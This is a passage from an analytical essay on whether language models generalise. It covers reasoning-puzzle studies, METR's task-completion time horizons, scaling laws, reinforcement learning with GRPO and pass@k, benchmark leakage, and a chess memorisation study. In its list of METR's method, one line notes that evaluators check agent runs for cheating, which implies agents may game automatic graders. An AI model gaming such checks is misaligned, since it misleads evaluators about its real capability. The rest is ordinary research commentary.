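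Apple researchers Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues made a similar case against newer models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They tested models trained to reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles whose size could be increased gradually. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

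On the easiest puzzles, ordinary versions of the models did as well as the reasoning versions or better. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning versions did better. Beyond some size, both scored close to zero, and on the Tower of Hanoi this happened by ten discs. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the correct algorithm in the prompt made little difference.

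Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), made three objections:

- The larger Hanoi solutions did not fit within the models' output limits, and some models said they were cutting the list short.
- Some of the puzzles about ferrying people across a river had no solution. With a boat for three, six or more pairs can't cross under the rules, yet the test counted this as failure.
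- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, instead of the moves themselves, several models wrote one correctly.

Lawsen later said the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but the objection about the river puzzles is correct. The objection about output limits is only partly right, because the models failed on puzzles well below the size that would exceed the limit. At roughly ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens fits the 4,095 moves of a 12-disc puzzle but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disc one.

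A small error rate would explain much of the Hanoi result without any sudden breakdown in reasoning. Ten discs need 1,023 moves. At 99.9% reliability per move, a model would succeed 36% of the time, and at 99.5%, less than 1% of the time, which looks like a collapse on a graph. The number of moves does not explain the failure on the river puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes 11. The Apple researchers suggested that the web contains few worked examples of the river puzzle at that size. The river puzzle also requires some search, whereas a simple rule gives every next move in Hanoi.

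*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), by Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues, trained small transformers from scratch to apply two operations to strings of four letters. One operation replaced each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, and the other moved the letters round the string by a fixed number of places. The networks learned to write the intermediate string and then the answer. Their accuracy was 100% on combinations of operations they had practised, but 0.01% on a new combination of the same operations. They also failed on strings one letter shorter or longer. A little further training on the new kind of problem corrected the failures.

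This is good evidence that writing out steps does not by itself make a network generalise. A network can learn to produce both the form and content of a derivation, then fail to produce either when the problem changes. The evidence is weaker for large models, because these networks had so few combinations to learn that training put little pressure on them to represent each operation separately, while a language model is trained on the same operations in thousands of settings.

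None of the three papers tests a model that is current in late 2026, and their tasks are no longer much of an obstacle to a model that can use tools. A Hanoi solver is a program of about five lines, and AI agents now complete software tasks that would take an expert many hours. Even without a solver, a model can complete a much longer chain of steps if each step is checked. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model supplied the current position and the strategy, and the model proposed one move. The system repeated the call until one move led the others by a set number of votes. The resulting solution contained no mistakes, although an unchecked model that erred once in 10,000 moves would have had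 practically no chance of finishing. But people had supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, so the experiment tested only whether the system could carry out a plan.

He and colleagues tested open reasoning models in 2026 on rearrangement problems written out in words. Without the written steps, the models' accuracy fell back to the level of guessing, and a chain of limited length helped less as the problems grew. The limit on a single pass therefore still applies to such models, which get round it by writing out their steps.

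### How long a task can agents finish?

Puzzles have steps that anyone can count. For practical work, the usual measure is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark automatically.
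2. It pays skilled people to do them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. It runs an AI agent on each task six times, with tools and a budget of tokens, and looks for cheating.
4. It fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, which can be written as P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent succeeds half the time, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people.

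METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, which requires chained steps because each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of what has already been tried.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because there are few very long tasks and many of the estimates of how long they take people are guesses. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January take people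 eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also added a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable. A precise figure from that set of tasks would therefore mean little for the best models of late 2026.

The trend is more certain than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for failed human attempts and other uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short. Modelling choices also affect the horizons. METR (2026) found that correcting one statistical mistake lowered those of recent models by up to 20%.

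The data don't support reading a tenfold longer time horizon as a tenfold longer chain of reliable steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, whereas a 30-minute task would be much harder than a 2-minute one if every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal error. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours was a far bigger achievement than going from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases.

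When GPT-5 repeatedly attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the failures were random slips, nearly all the tasks would have had mixed results. Many failures must therefore come from something in a particular task that GPT-5 can't do. We would expect this if Cunningham is right that agents fail at long tasks because those tasks contain a rare part, but also if some tasks are harder than others of the same length for any other reason.

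Agents do worse at real work, which is less tidy than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on how agents perform inside the company. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks to do with running models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such figures with an extrapolation of METR's trend, which put the best models' horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September at an 80% success rate. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

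The comparison is rough. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, its best model may not be one that OpenAI or Google was using, and the gap shrinks to 33 and 41 times when Naam matches the models. Some internal tasks may also have been impossible, which would especially lower a figure based on 80% success. Still, the gap between 12 minutes and a success rate of 46% at two to four hours is informative if both describe the same kind of work. If the risk of error were constant throughout a task, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks should complete 80% of tasks lasting about 50 minutes, rather than 12. The agents seem to fail quite often on short tasks yet finish many long ones, so task length alone is a poor guide to why they fail.

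METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), responded to the shortage of hard tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it added much longer tasks and some that no program can mark. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent debugging a program can run it after every change, but it has no equivalent way to check, partway through designing a test, whether the test will be useful.

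## What larger models, more data and reinforcement learning add

Between GPT-3 and the agents that METR now tests, developers enlarged their models, trained them on much more text and added reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Larger models and more text reduce prediction error so regularly that developers can forecast the error before they train a model. Working out what a model has learned as its error falls is much harder.

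### The scaling law

The usual formula for a language model's prediction error is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average error per token on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible error, which would remain however large the model and its training data became, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. A/N^a is the extra error due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra error due to limited data. The constants A and B set the scale of these terms, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

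Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced this law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They fitted it to more than 400 models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives their estimates as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, a ≈ 0.34 and b ≈ 0.28. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives an extra error of about 0.08 from limited size and 0.16 from limited data, using natural logarithms. Ten times as many parameters would cut the 0.08 to 0.04, and ten times as much text would cut the 0.16 to 0.09. Halving the error from limited data takes about 12 times as much text.

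The law also implied that most large models of the time were too big for their data. For a fixed training budget, the lowest error comes from using about 20 tokens per parameter. A model of GPT-3's size should therefore have been trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, roughly ten times as many as OpenAI used. Stacking more layers without adding enough data was an inefficient way to lower the error, whether or not a lower error leads to AGI.

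A smooth fall in L is weak evidence about what a model is learning, because very different methods can produce it. Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* that even a lookup table improves with scale. A program that stores its training text and guesses at random about everything else would eventually reach the irreducible error, given enough data and storage. A language model differs from such a table in how fast its error falls and whether it becomes low enough at an affordable cost. A lower average error also doesn't guarantee better results on a given task. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) calls the error a possibly imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks.

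### Learning ever rarer patterns

One explanation of the law comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate facts and skills, which they call quanta. A network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and scaling adds more of them, starting with the most useful. The mathematics takes four steps:

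1. Rank the patterns by how often they help to predict text, and suppose that the k-th has a frequency proportional to k^−(1+s), where s is a positive number.
2. A network that has learned the n most common patterns still makes errors wherever it needs one of the others. Adding up the frequencies of those others gives a remaining error roughly proportional to n^−s.
3. Suppose that learning a pattern takes a fixed number of examples. The k-th pattern's share of D training examples is proportional to D × k^−(1+s), so the number of patterns that occur often enough is proportional to D^(1/(1+s)).
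4. Putting this number in place of n makes the remaining error proportional to D^(−s/(1+s)).

Ten times the data therefore divides the reducible error by 10^(s/(1+s)). If s = 0.5, the network learns about 4.6 times as many patterns, and 46% of the reducible error remains. Another tenfold increase leaves 22% of the original. If the network's size is the limit instead, and each pattern takes up the same number of parameters, then n is proportional to N, and ten times the parameters leaves 32%.

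The theory predicts that the two exponents in the scaling law are related by b = a/(1 + a). With Hoffmann's a of 0.34, b should be 0.25, but the measured value is 0.28. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory usually underestimates how quickly error falls with more training. The paper proposes a rival model in which learning one skill triggers the learning of the next. This model predicts that the two exponents are equal.

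To show that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial tasks, some common and some rare. In each task, the network had to tell whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned each task rather suddenly, but the average error over all 500 fell smoothly.

The evidence from language models is weaker. As models got larger, the error on a few tokens dropped suddenly, but on most it fell gradually. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the tokens that improved gradually depend on several patterns, though they admit that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters training would adjust to predict them better. Some groups were recognisable skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory predicted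 that group sizes would follow a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is large enough that many other theories would also pass the test.

If the theory is right, scale could add more than shallow patterns, because a quantum can be an algorithm as well as a fact. A rule that covers many cases is also useful more often than any one of those cases, so a network should learn it earlier. But the theory also implies that a network never learns a pattern that has fewer than the required number of examples in its training data. Rarer patterns take more data to learn, as in Feldman's long-tail argument, so each further gain needs more data than the last.

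The theory also assumes that learning one pattern doesn't make the next one easier to learn, whereas Ngo expected that it would. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that skills may depend on one another and that larger networks learn more from the same data. Anthropic found that its larger model shares more features between languages, which also suggests that scale does more than add more separate patterns.

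### The case for scale, and Skalse's objections

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that general intelligence may need little besides size. Once a network design can make use of more computing power, training larger versions on enough varied data should produce increasingly sophisticated behaviour, because such behaviour becomes the easiest way to predict the data.

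Gwern describes what a language model learns as its prediction error falls. Guessing the next character at random gives an error of 8 bits per character, and knowing how common each letter is reduces that to about 5. Learning words and spelling brings it to 3 or 4, and learning associations between words brings it below 3. Between 1 and 2 bits, the output passes for human writing for a few sentences. Gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits. To reach that level, Gwern argues, a model would have to stop making mistakes about causes, logic and people's intentions, so "the last bits are deepest". These mistakes add little to the average error. For example, a model that chose "he" or "she" at random would do less than 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always got the pronoun right.

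On this account, a model memorises first because that is quick, but it cannot store every sum on the internet, so eventually the simplest way to predict sums is to do arithmetic. Ngo described the same mechanism a year later. Studies of actual models have only partly confirmed it, since the networks Nikankin and colleagues examined did arithmetic with a bag of heuristics.

Gwern also gave reasons for doubt. The argument shows that a model with a low enough error would have to be intelligent, but not that anyone can train one. Training might require more text than exists or a model far too large to build, or the model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason.

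Even a perfect predictor would sometimes produce false statements, because it has to match what people write. If a text from 2020 contains the words "Here is my proof of the Riemann hypothesis", the most likely continuation is a wrong proof, even if the model could produce a correct one. A model might therefore have abilities that don't appear in its output, and training it only to predict text does not reward the model for using them.

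Skalse summarised ten arguments against relying on scale, without presenting them as his own position. One was that GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 had already beaten people at predicting the next word without matching them at answering questions. Gwern thought models were still well short of human performance at prediction, but the two claims don't necessarily conflict, because Skalse compared how often the guesses were right and Gwern used estimates of how many bits people need per character. Skalse's comparison shows at least that guessing the next word as accurately as people do isn't enough to match them at answering questions.

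He also warned that a method may make early progress towards a goal and still be unable to reach it. Decision trees, which classify things through a series of yes-or-no questions, can correctly label 45% of the pictures in the CIFAR-10 collection but cannot reach 99%.

His arguments about generalisation are more relevant to shallow patterns. A child can do well on an arithmetic test by memorising special cases, such as multiplying by 0, 1 or 11, without learning to multiply. Similarly, a simple network trained to copy binary numbers using only odd examples may not learn to copy even ones, because nothing in its design makes "copy every digit" a simple rule.

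A commenter replied that four of the ten arguments, including the one about generalisation, would also apply to people. Skalse answered that brains are not blank networks trained by gradient descent. He also offered the comparison of an enormous random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. If trained on GPT-3's data, it would probably write impressively and improve with more data, yet few people would expect it to become an AGI.

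Skalse's comparison of language models to a vote among decision trees is a good reminder that fluent output and steady improvement are not enough to establish general intelligence. It now describes language models less well, since researchers have found representations of board positions and of concepts shared between languages inside trained networks, which a vote among decision trees would not obviously produce. Some of his other examples are out of date, such as GPT-3's ability to play chess but not to solve a maze described in words. His argument that models may be able to learn everything, but only from an impractical amount of data, has held up better. It is another form of the weak claim.

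### How much text is left

In 2024, Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues found that models trained on pictures and captions needed exponentially more examples of a concept to make linear gains in accuracy on it. If one gain took ten times the examples, two gains of that size took a hundred times. The result is now mostly of historical interest, and it concerns recognising things in pictures, not reasoning. But it illustrates why rare concepts are a problem for a method that relies on finding more examples.

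Text is also running short. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of usable public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, halving the error due to limited data would take about 180 trillion tokens. Halving it again would take more than 2,000 trillion, over six times the estimated stock. Developers can repeat text, but *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the scaling law in which repeated tokens add less and less.

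The leading laboratories don't publish what they train on, so nobody outside them knows how close they are to running out of human text. They can buy private text and have models write more, so the shortage need not stop progress, but lowering the error much further with human text alone looks impractical. Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem because it trains a model on its own attempts.

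### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Many problems in mathematics and programming have answers that a program can check. A common way to train on them is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, for example eight.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.
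3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. Gradient descent makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of the eight attempts are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. The method doesn't identify which step made an attempt succeed, but over many problems, steps that occur more often in successes than in failures become more likely.

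If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, all eight fail more than 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning can therefore only strengthen what the model already does occasionally, which is why researchers disagree about whether it creates abilities or selects among existing ones.

To tell the difference, they usually measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p,

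pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the easier problem in 10% of attempts and the harder one in 2%. Afterwards, it solves the easier one in 90% of attempts and never solves the harder one. The model has become much more useful, because its average pass@1 has risen from 6% to 45%, but it can solve fewer problems, so its pass@256 has fallen from over 99% to 50%.

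*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. On mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, the models did better after reinforcement learning when they had one attempt at each problem, but the original models did better when both had tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts on one mathematics test, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than the version trained with reinforcement learning. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

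Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the original model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved on a school mathematics test, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised then, made good reasoning more likely but didn't add new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on the reasoning of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

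Even if that conclusion holds everywhere, selection is still valuable. A method that works once in 256 attempts is of little use unless something can check every attempt, and it is too unreliable to be one step of a long task. If training makes the method 99% reliable, the model can use it in longer tasks.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning builds new skills

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning does more than select among abilities a model already has comes from tasks that require combining skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model separate ways of transforming a string of characters, then trained it on combinations of them with reinforcement learning. The model learned to apply combinations it had not practised, including some with more than two transformations. The ability also carried over to a different task for which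 the model had learned only the separate skills. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

The effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model practises. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on separate mathematical skills became good at each one but usually failed problems that combined them. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of joined problems and tested them on sets of three. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of these, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising separate skills may not be enough for a model to learn to combine them, while practising combinations also improves the separate skills.

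Further training with reinforcement learning can also enable a model to solve problems it previously failed to solve. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer to rewrite strings by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems one step at a time would have exceeded that limit. On the two hardest levels, the original model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

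The researchers knew every rule, so they could see how the model did this. For about the first 5,000 rounds of training, it mostly got better at single steps. It then began to merge steps, for example turning "bae" directly into "a", and by about round 12,500 these shortcuts outnumbered single steps. The researchers would have missed this change in a shorter experiment. They also tried training the model further on its own successful attempts. The model improved faster at first but then stalled, because it copied useless or invalid steps along with the good ones.

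They repeated the test with a 4-billion-parameter language model that had to simplify logical circuits. It learned shortcuts that worked with new variable names, so it had not just memorised particular strings. In seven of nine test circuits, it also correctly replaced "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X, a shortcut that training had never required. This shortcut works because the part in brackets is always false.

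This is a small, visible case of a network building a deeper pattern out of shallower ones. However, the token limit was set to make the problems hard, and the original model might have solved many of them in small steps under a higher limit. The shortcuts also appeared reliably only when pretraining had included chains of reductions that reinforcement learning could compress, and not when it had included the same steps in isolation.

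Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer the best explanation of why the studies disagree. They pretrained small models on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then improved pass@1 on problems of that length but never pass@128. When the reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, pass@128 on longer problems rose by up to 42 percentage points. Training on much harder problems didn't bring the same gains. On this account, Yue and colleagues found no new abilities because they tested models on mathematics and programming that pretraining had already covered well.

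The models also needed some pretraining on a new setting, such as problems about a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning could extend their skills to the setting if it made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, but 0.1% was too little. Under GRPO, a model learns only from problems that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, which explains these results well.

### What 2026 work adds

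Some of the disagreement over whether reinforcement learning adds new skills is about what counts as new. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or either way at random. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the versions trained on one strategy levelled off at 50% to 60% accuracy, while the version trained on both learned which to use and exceeded 95%. The researchers saw no new strategies. They class the ability to chain more steps as an improvement to an existing strategy, whereas Yuan and colleagues call it a new skill. For AGI, it matters more whether a combined skill can become a building block for the next round of training. Abdulsalam and colleagues showed models reusing the shortcuts they had found, but none of these studies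 followed the process through many rounds of increasing difficulty.

Other results suggest that released models have gained few new abilities from reinforcement learning. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 open models with their earlier versions, which could already reason at length but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or answering more reliably. Solving problems that the earlier model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the later model had solved, and confirmed the result for just 3.5% of them.

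But pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed in 256 attempts. During training, the model became able to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve other problems. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also found that practice on hard problems made new ones solvable, but the model forgot easier ones.

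Studies of models' internals suggest that reinforcement learning changes them modestly. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* found that internal representations stayed largely the same, and *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the final choice of output but not how models represent arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features linked to reasoning that were absent early in reinforcement learning but present at the end. These findings are compatible if reinforcement learning mostly reuses what pretraining built and occasionally adds to it.

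Better training methods may add more. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised pass@256 above that of the original models by giving them a teacher's help on problems slightly too hard for them. Some of the new reasoning therefore came from the teacher, as in distillation. *KARL* (2026) trained agents to search for information, and the trained model scored higher with two attempts than the original did with sixteen. The gain is large, but sixteen attempts are too few to rule out that the original would have matched the trained model if given hundreds.

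Nearly all this evidence comes from fairly short training runs on open models of at most 32 billion parameters. It shows that reinforcement learning can build new procedures but often doesn't. It can't establish how much reinforcement learning contributed to the abilities of the best models of late 2026, because their developers don't release the versions from before that training.

### More of the same process, or a different one?

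Commenters on Skalse's arguments disagreed about whether OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions, counted as scaling. Skalse saw it as a big transformer with minor additions. A commenter replied that the additions had produced huge gains, so scale was no longer the main strategy. The same dispute applies to reinforcement learning, which has changed what models learn from but still uses the same kind of network and gradient descent.

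Scale still affects how well a model performs after reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model at several points in its pretraining and found that versions that performed better beforehand also performed better afterwards. A larger or better-trained model also solves more problems at least occasionally, so it has more successful attempts to learn from.

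Reinforcement learning nevertheless changes which patterns a model learns. In pretraining, a pattern's frequency in human writing determines whether a model learns it. In reinforcement learning, developers can take a pattern that people seldom write down and make it common, in the terms of Michaud and colleagues, by setting a thousand problems that need it. They reward the model for using the pattern successfully, not for sounding like its training data.

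Progress since 2021 has therefore come from both scaling and changing the process, and no one has measured how much each contributed. This progress doesn't test Yudkowsky's suspicion that "Stack More Layers" alone would not lead to AGI, because no leading developer has relied on layers alone. It also doesn't test the claim that memorising ever more human text would be enough. Today's systems do test Yudkowsky's doubt that large amounts of gradient descent on large transformers would find deep, overlapping patterns, because reinforcement learning is still gradient descent on a transformer. They test it best in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked easily and reliably. In fields without such checks, models still depend much more on how often people have written about a problem.

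## Tests on tasks the training data does not contain

A correct answer is evidence of generalisation only if the model could not have recalled it. Outsiders can't check the leading models' training data for the answer, so they use four other methods, all of which can give misleading results. They look for signs of leaked answers, alter familiar tasks, compare performance in common and rare situations, or invent new tasks and keep them secret.

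### Leaked answers

Most well-known benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) looked for signs of this in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. It tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

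A web search found the correct answer and much of the wording for 13.8% of a sample of 513 questions. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite 100 other questions to describe the key people or things instead of naming them. The models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Accuracy fell by 14.6 percentage points for two models but did not fall for GPT-4o, which had written the new versions. The new versions may also have been harder or less clear for anyone, and the researchers did not test people on both versions.

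In a third experiment, the researchers hid one of the wrong options, told the model which option was right, and asked for the hidden text. The models reproduced it word for word 14.2% of the time on average. This is better evidence of a leak, because knowing a subject doesn't reveal which wrong answers an examiner made up. Some MMLU options, however, such as "True, False", are easy to guess from the others. The headline result, that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorisation, is less convincing because it includes questions for which a model only supplied a missing word, and a general knowledge of language is often enough to do that. Reddy M and Karmakar estimated that leaks add three to five percentage points to scores, but they calculated this by multiplying the reported accuracy by the share of leaked questions and a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than measuring it.

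In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) looked for memorised code by making small changes to the input that a person would ignore. They increased the changes in steps and recorded the largest drop in output quality between consecutive steps. Quality should fall abruptly if the model memorised the answer and gradually if it learned a method. Across eight open code models and 19 benchmarks, the highest drops were about 0.8, including StarCoder's on APPS, a set of programming problems in its training data.

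But two benchmarks that many researchers suspect have leaked into training data showed little sign of memorisation. Drops were 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of real software bugs, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security repairs. A model may therefore have seen a benchmark in training without relying on stored answers to it. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a large drop can also mean that the model never learned the method well, which could be mistaken for memorisation.

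### Altered versions of familiar tasks

The best-known studies that altered familiar tasks are now mostly of historical interest. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed an unstated assumption of ordinary tasks, such as the number base used in addition. 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine, where each column carries at nine. GPT-4 was almost perfect in base ten and much worse in base nine, although the method is the same. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was unlikely.

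*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, turned school mathematics problems into templates and changed the names and numbers, which lowered most models' scores somewhat. Adding an irrelevant remark had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by up to 65%. When a problem about picking kiwis included the remark that five of them were smaller than average, some models subtracted the five.

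These results fit the view that models of that time relied heavily on familiar surface patterns. They don't show that the models only recalled answers, because a model that did would have scored close to zero on the altered versions. Base nine arithmetic is also harder for people, so part of the drop in scores may reflect difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. Later models depend less on familiar wording. When McCoy's group tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, it did much better than earlier models on rare versions of tasks, but it still did best when the answer was a likely piece of text.

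### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

More recent models still showed a large drop in chess. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, compared positions that a model is more or less likely to have met in training. They used 500 of each of three kinds:

- Familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
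- Less familiar positions came from ten random legal moves by each side and did not appear in the database.
- Unfamiliar positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The models received each position as a line of text and had to give the best move. With reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, they made far more illegal moves in unfamiliar positions:

| Model | Familiar | Less familiar | Unfamiliar |
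|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Pleiss and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. It suggests that the models had not learned the rules as a single procedure they could apply in one pass. But placing pieces on random squares probably leaves a king in check more often, which makes most moves illegal. Some moves also counted as illegal only because the model wrote them incorrectly. This happened in 14.4% of Claude's answers, though a second notation gave the same overall pattern.

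The researchers also used Stockfish to measure how much each move lost, in hundredths of a pawn. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost an average of 12 per move in familiar positions and 299, or about three pawns, in unfamiliar ones. These losses were smaller than with minimal reasoning, by 77% in familiar positions and 65% in unfamiliar ones.

Pleiss and colleagues argue that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because each 1,000 tokens of it helped less in unfamiliar chess positions. This conclusion does not follow, because GPT-5 wrote five times as much about those positions, and people also get less from each extra minute on a harder problem. The specialised program Leela Chess Zero never broke a rule, but its average loss ranged from 4 to 54 depending on the kind of position, so some kinds must be harder or make mistakes more damaging. The study had no human players, so it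 can't test Cunningham's prediction that rarity affects models more than people. Even GPT-5, the only model it tested with more than minimal reasoning, is now well behind the best models.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

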